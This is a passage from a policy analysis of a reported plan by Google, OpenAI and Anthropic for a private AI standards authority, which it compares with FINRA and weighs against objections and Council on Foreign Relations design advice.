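Almost all other details of the plan come from unnamed sources. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

李 lists four planned functions for the authority. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and specify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. The last function could be useful because Wang and colleagues found the White House pledges so vague that two researchers often disagreed about whether a company had kept them.

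The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. Some members doubted that the Center had enough resources.

The group was also discussing candidates to lead the authority, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI; and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached some of these people, so the list is better evidence of the kind of leader the companies wanted than of who would accept.

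On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI followed in October, but it is voluntary, like the earlier White House pledges.

### How FINRA makes firms comply

FINRA has authority over firms because any firm that trades securities for the public in the United States must register with the SEC and, in nearly all cases, join FINRA. Individual brokers must pass qualifying exams.

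FINRA's staff examine firms and can bring disciplinary cases, which may end in a fine, suspension or expulsion. Expulsion is rare, but a firm that loses its membership generally cannot continue dealing with the public.

As FINRA's overseer, the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals from firms that it has punished.

Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member when his investment fraud collapsed in December 2008. Examiners had inspected the brokerage over the years without exposing the fraud, which Madoff ran through an advisory business outside FINRA's jurisdiction. The SEC had jurisdiction over that business and missed the fraud too. An AI standards body that examined only models awaiting release would have a similar gap, because it would not examine the systems a company used internally.

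FINRA also depends on industry funding. Its rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, but *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes a worry about "composition drift". Public members may develop conflicts of interest of their own, so that the board gradually pays less attention to the public without breaking its membership rules.

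### Comparing FINRA with the AI plans

The September plan is closer to FINRA in the work it would do than in the power it would have.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody at first; later, any developer deploying a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
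| Examination | Its own staff examine firms | It tests models up to 30 days before release | It supports outside testing and might also run tests |
| Incident reports | Firms must report certain violations and complaints | Developers work with it on critical weaknesses found after release | It sets rules for reporting safety and security incidents |
| Outside auditors | It relies mainly on its own examiners | It encourages them to develop | It certifies them |
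| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no deployment in the US for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Government overseer | SEC | Federal government | None |

Certifying auditors would give the authority some power, mostly over the auditors. It could withdraw a careless auditor's certificate, but a developer with a bad audit would lose nothing unless customers, insurers or regulators required a good one. The chemical industry's experience is discouraging, since researchers found no clear improvement in emissions or accidents after Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory.

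Incident reports might achieve more if the authority published them and named the companies. Journalists and customers could then compare developers, which is difficult when each company decides what to disclose. Confidential reports would help engineers learn from one another's mistakes, as the Forum's agreement already does, but would put little outside pressure on the companies. Accounts of the plan do not specify whether the reports would be public or confidential.

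Suppose testers discover, 11 days before a model's planned release, that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. In the final stage of Hassabis's proposal, the company could not deploy the model in the United States until it passed testing. In the voluntary stage, and under the September plan as reported, the company could still release it on schedule.

Many companies would probably delay such a model anyway. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August without any outside body telling it to. A standards body would matter more when the result was ambiguous, the company was losing customers to a rival, and its managers were inclined to interpret the evidence in their own favour, but a company in that position is also the least likely to follow a rule it can ignore without consequences.

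### Objections and replies

#### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agrees that AI needs rules but questions who should write them and who will benefit.

Cohere has an interest in the answer, since a demanding common standard might burden it more than its rivals. Its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed. The objection is still serious, because if three companies choose the tests, they can choose ones their own models pass easily, or set reporting requirements that only a large company can afford.

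Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have a similar concern. 李 reports fears within the industry that the authority could become a barrier to entry and shut these developers out of writing the standards. Sources expected Meta and many developers of open models to avoid the first round of assessments. If their models became capable enough, the rules could cover them later, and they might then have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

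Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this. It reserves places on the board for open-model developers, exempts start-ups and universities whose models fall below the thresholds, and lets anyone become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model. These protections would depend on the authority's charter, and the September reports do not indicate that the three companies have adopted them.

There is also good reason to include open models. Their developers cannot recall them, so testing before release is more important, even if the requirement is harder on those developers.

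#### Whether there should be a new body at all

Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Huang had business reasons to oppose a slowdown, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, but he also rejected the argument for one, calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science".

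Companies may still have reason to test for more ordinary dangers, even if people disagree about such extreme predictions. Meserole, who represents Meta and its rivals, told Congress that criminals and hackers linked to four governments were already using advanced models in cyberattacks.

Foreign competition is a stronger practical argument against a new body. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, took it as a sign that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models. A private authority would be especially vulnerable, since its members would have to wait while companies outside it sold competing products. Hassabis's compulsory stage would reduce this disadvantage within the United States, where foreign frontier models would have to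 pass the same tests, but not in other countries.

#### Whether self-regulation is enough

Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation, but warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

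The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis is more worried about political control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator controlled by the White House.

Recent events partly support both sides. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes", and a regulator under his orders might not enforce much. Yet his administration also imposed the June restrictions on Anthropic, which went further than the company thought the risks justified. These episodes suggest that direct White House control would be unpredictable, but they don't show that a body without government backing would be effective. FINRA's position under the SEC suggests that other arrangements are possible.

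#### Antitrust law

Antitrust law limits AI industry associations, as it limited those of the chemical industry. Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) reports that the body the three companies are planning might need a law to avoid competition problems.

Some functions carry more antitrust risk than others. Publishing a method for testing models is fairly ordinary for a standards organisation. Coordinating a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested, would require the market's leading competitors to agree to develop their products more slowly. Even the Forum, which only shares information, built legal safeguards into its system, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows.

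Antitrust law could therefore keep the authority weak even if its founders wanted it to be strong. Congress could pass an exemption, but legislators would probably want some public control in return. The companies would then be subject to the kind of government oversight they had failed to obtain.

#### Whether another organisation would help

李 cites a report in The Information in which someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum gave a more sceptical explanation. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, whether or not it will solve the problem.

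The three companies could reply that the new authority would do things the Forum does not, particularly certifying auditors and setting rules for incident reports. They could instead have expanded the Forum, whose tasks already include supporting standards. Meta's membership may be one reason they did not. An association that needs Meta's cooperation would struggle to adopt standards that Zuckerberg opposes. A smaller group can agree more easily, but it leaves out the companies that objected.

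### Design advice from the Council on Foreign Relations

In July, when a government-backed body still looked likely, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published detailed advice on designing one. The advice came from Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency; Elham Tabassi, former chief AI adviser at the government's main standards institute; and Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy at the council. The council takes no position on the subject.

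#### Money and access

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with the way credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. A company that issued a bond paid the agency that rated it, which gave the agency a reason to rate the bond generously.

One proposal is to divide AI safety work among separate organisations. The people who decide what counts as "safe" or "tested" would receive no money from AI companies. The companies could pay for shared testing tools through an engineering group such as MLCommons, so that results from different testers are comparable. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, might work with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

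This would make it harder for a company to buy a lenient standard, but the three experts do not say who would pay for writing the standards. Hassabis expects to need substantial industry funding to attract good researchers and buy enough computing power. Separating the functions helps because writing standards should cost far less than running the tests, but someone outside the industry would still have to fund the writing reliably for years.

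Outside testers also need access to models, which developers currently give for one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues recommend combining several years of funding and model access in one agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover models that companies use internally but have not released, which would close the gap in Hassabis's proposal.

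#### Secrets, staff and unreliable tests

A body that tested every frontier model would become a valuable target for spies. Some of its discoveries, such as a new method of attacking power stations, would be dangerous to publish, and FINRA has never had to handle secrets of this kind.

The proposed solution is to decide in advance who sees what. The public would get a general rating, the developer would get confidential findings, and a small group with security clearance would get the dangerous details. Intelligence officials could help testers understand real threats, but should not write the tests. Without clear limits, the government might classify more and more of the work, and the public would have to trust ratings it could not check.

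Recruiting testers will be difficult because most people with the necessary skills work for the companies. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships that require a period of service, stable careers, and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators do not use the job to prepare for a better-paid one at a developer. Certifying auditors, as the September plan envisages, could help create such a profession.

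The tests are still immature. Models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, test reports often omit the uncertainty in their results, and a company can change a model after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring rather than one version of a model at one time. They also recommend that the body acknowledge that its early results are provisional.

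This is sensible because models change quickly, but it makes restraint harder to enforce. A company can more easily dispute a provisional result, and a company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model. Responsible Care's reviewers similarly checked whether companies had suitable plans but did not establish whether the plans worked. A standards body could reduce this problem by setting a few clear limits as well as reviewing procedures. For example, it could refuse to approve any model that gives amateurs usable instructions for a biological weapon.

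#### Who should design the body

Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may be reluctant to accept standards from an American organisation that AI companies fund. The public may also have little faith in a body that tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start, and protecting funding for work on people's rights.

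They say less about penalties. The July proposal would eventually have barred models that failed its tests from the American market, so a separate system of fines may have seemed less urgent. Without the government, the companies would have to create their own penalty, perhaps a large deposit that a member would lose if it broke the rules, though antitrust law might limit even that.

Their other main recommendation is that the companies should not lead the design. Instead, a small coalition including a defence research institution, a civil-society group and measurement experts would work with the developers and the government. But in September the companies' working group was considering candidates to run the authority, including Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's parent foundation. Christiano is a respected safety researcher and might be an excellent adviser, but under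 rules like those Nguyen and colleagues propose, he would probably have to leave that board first.
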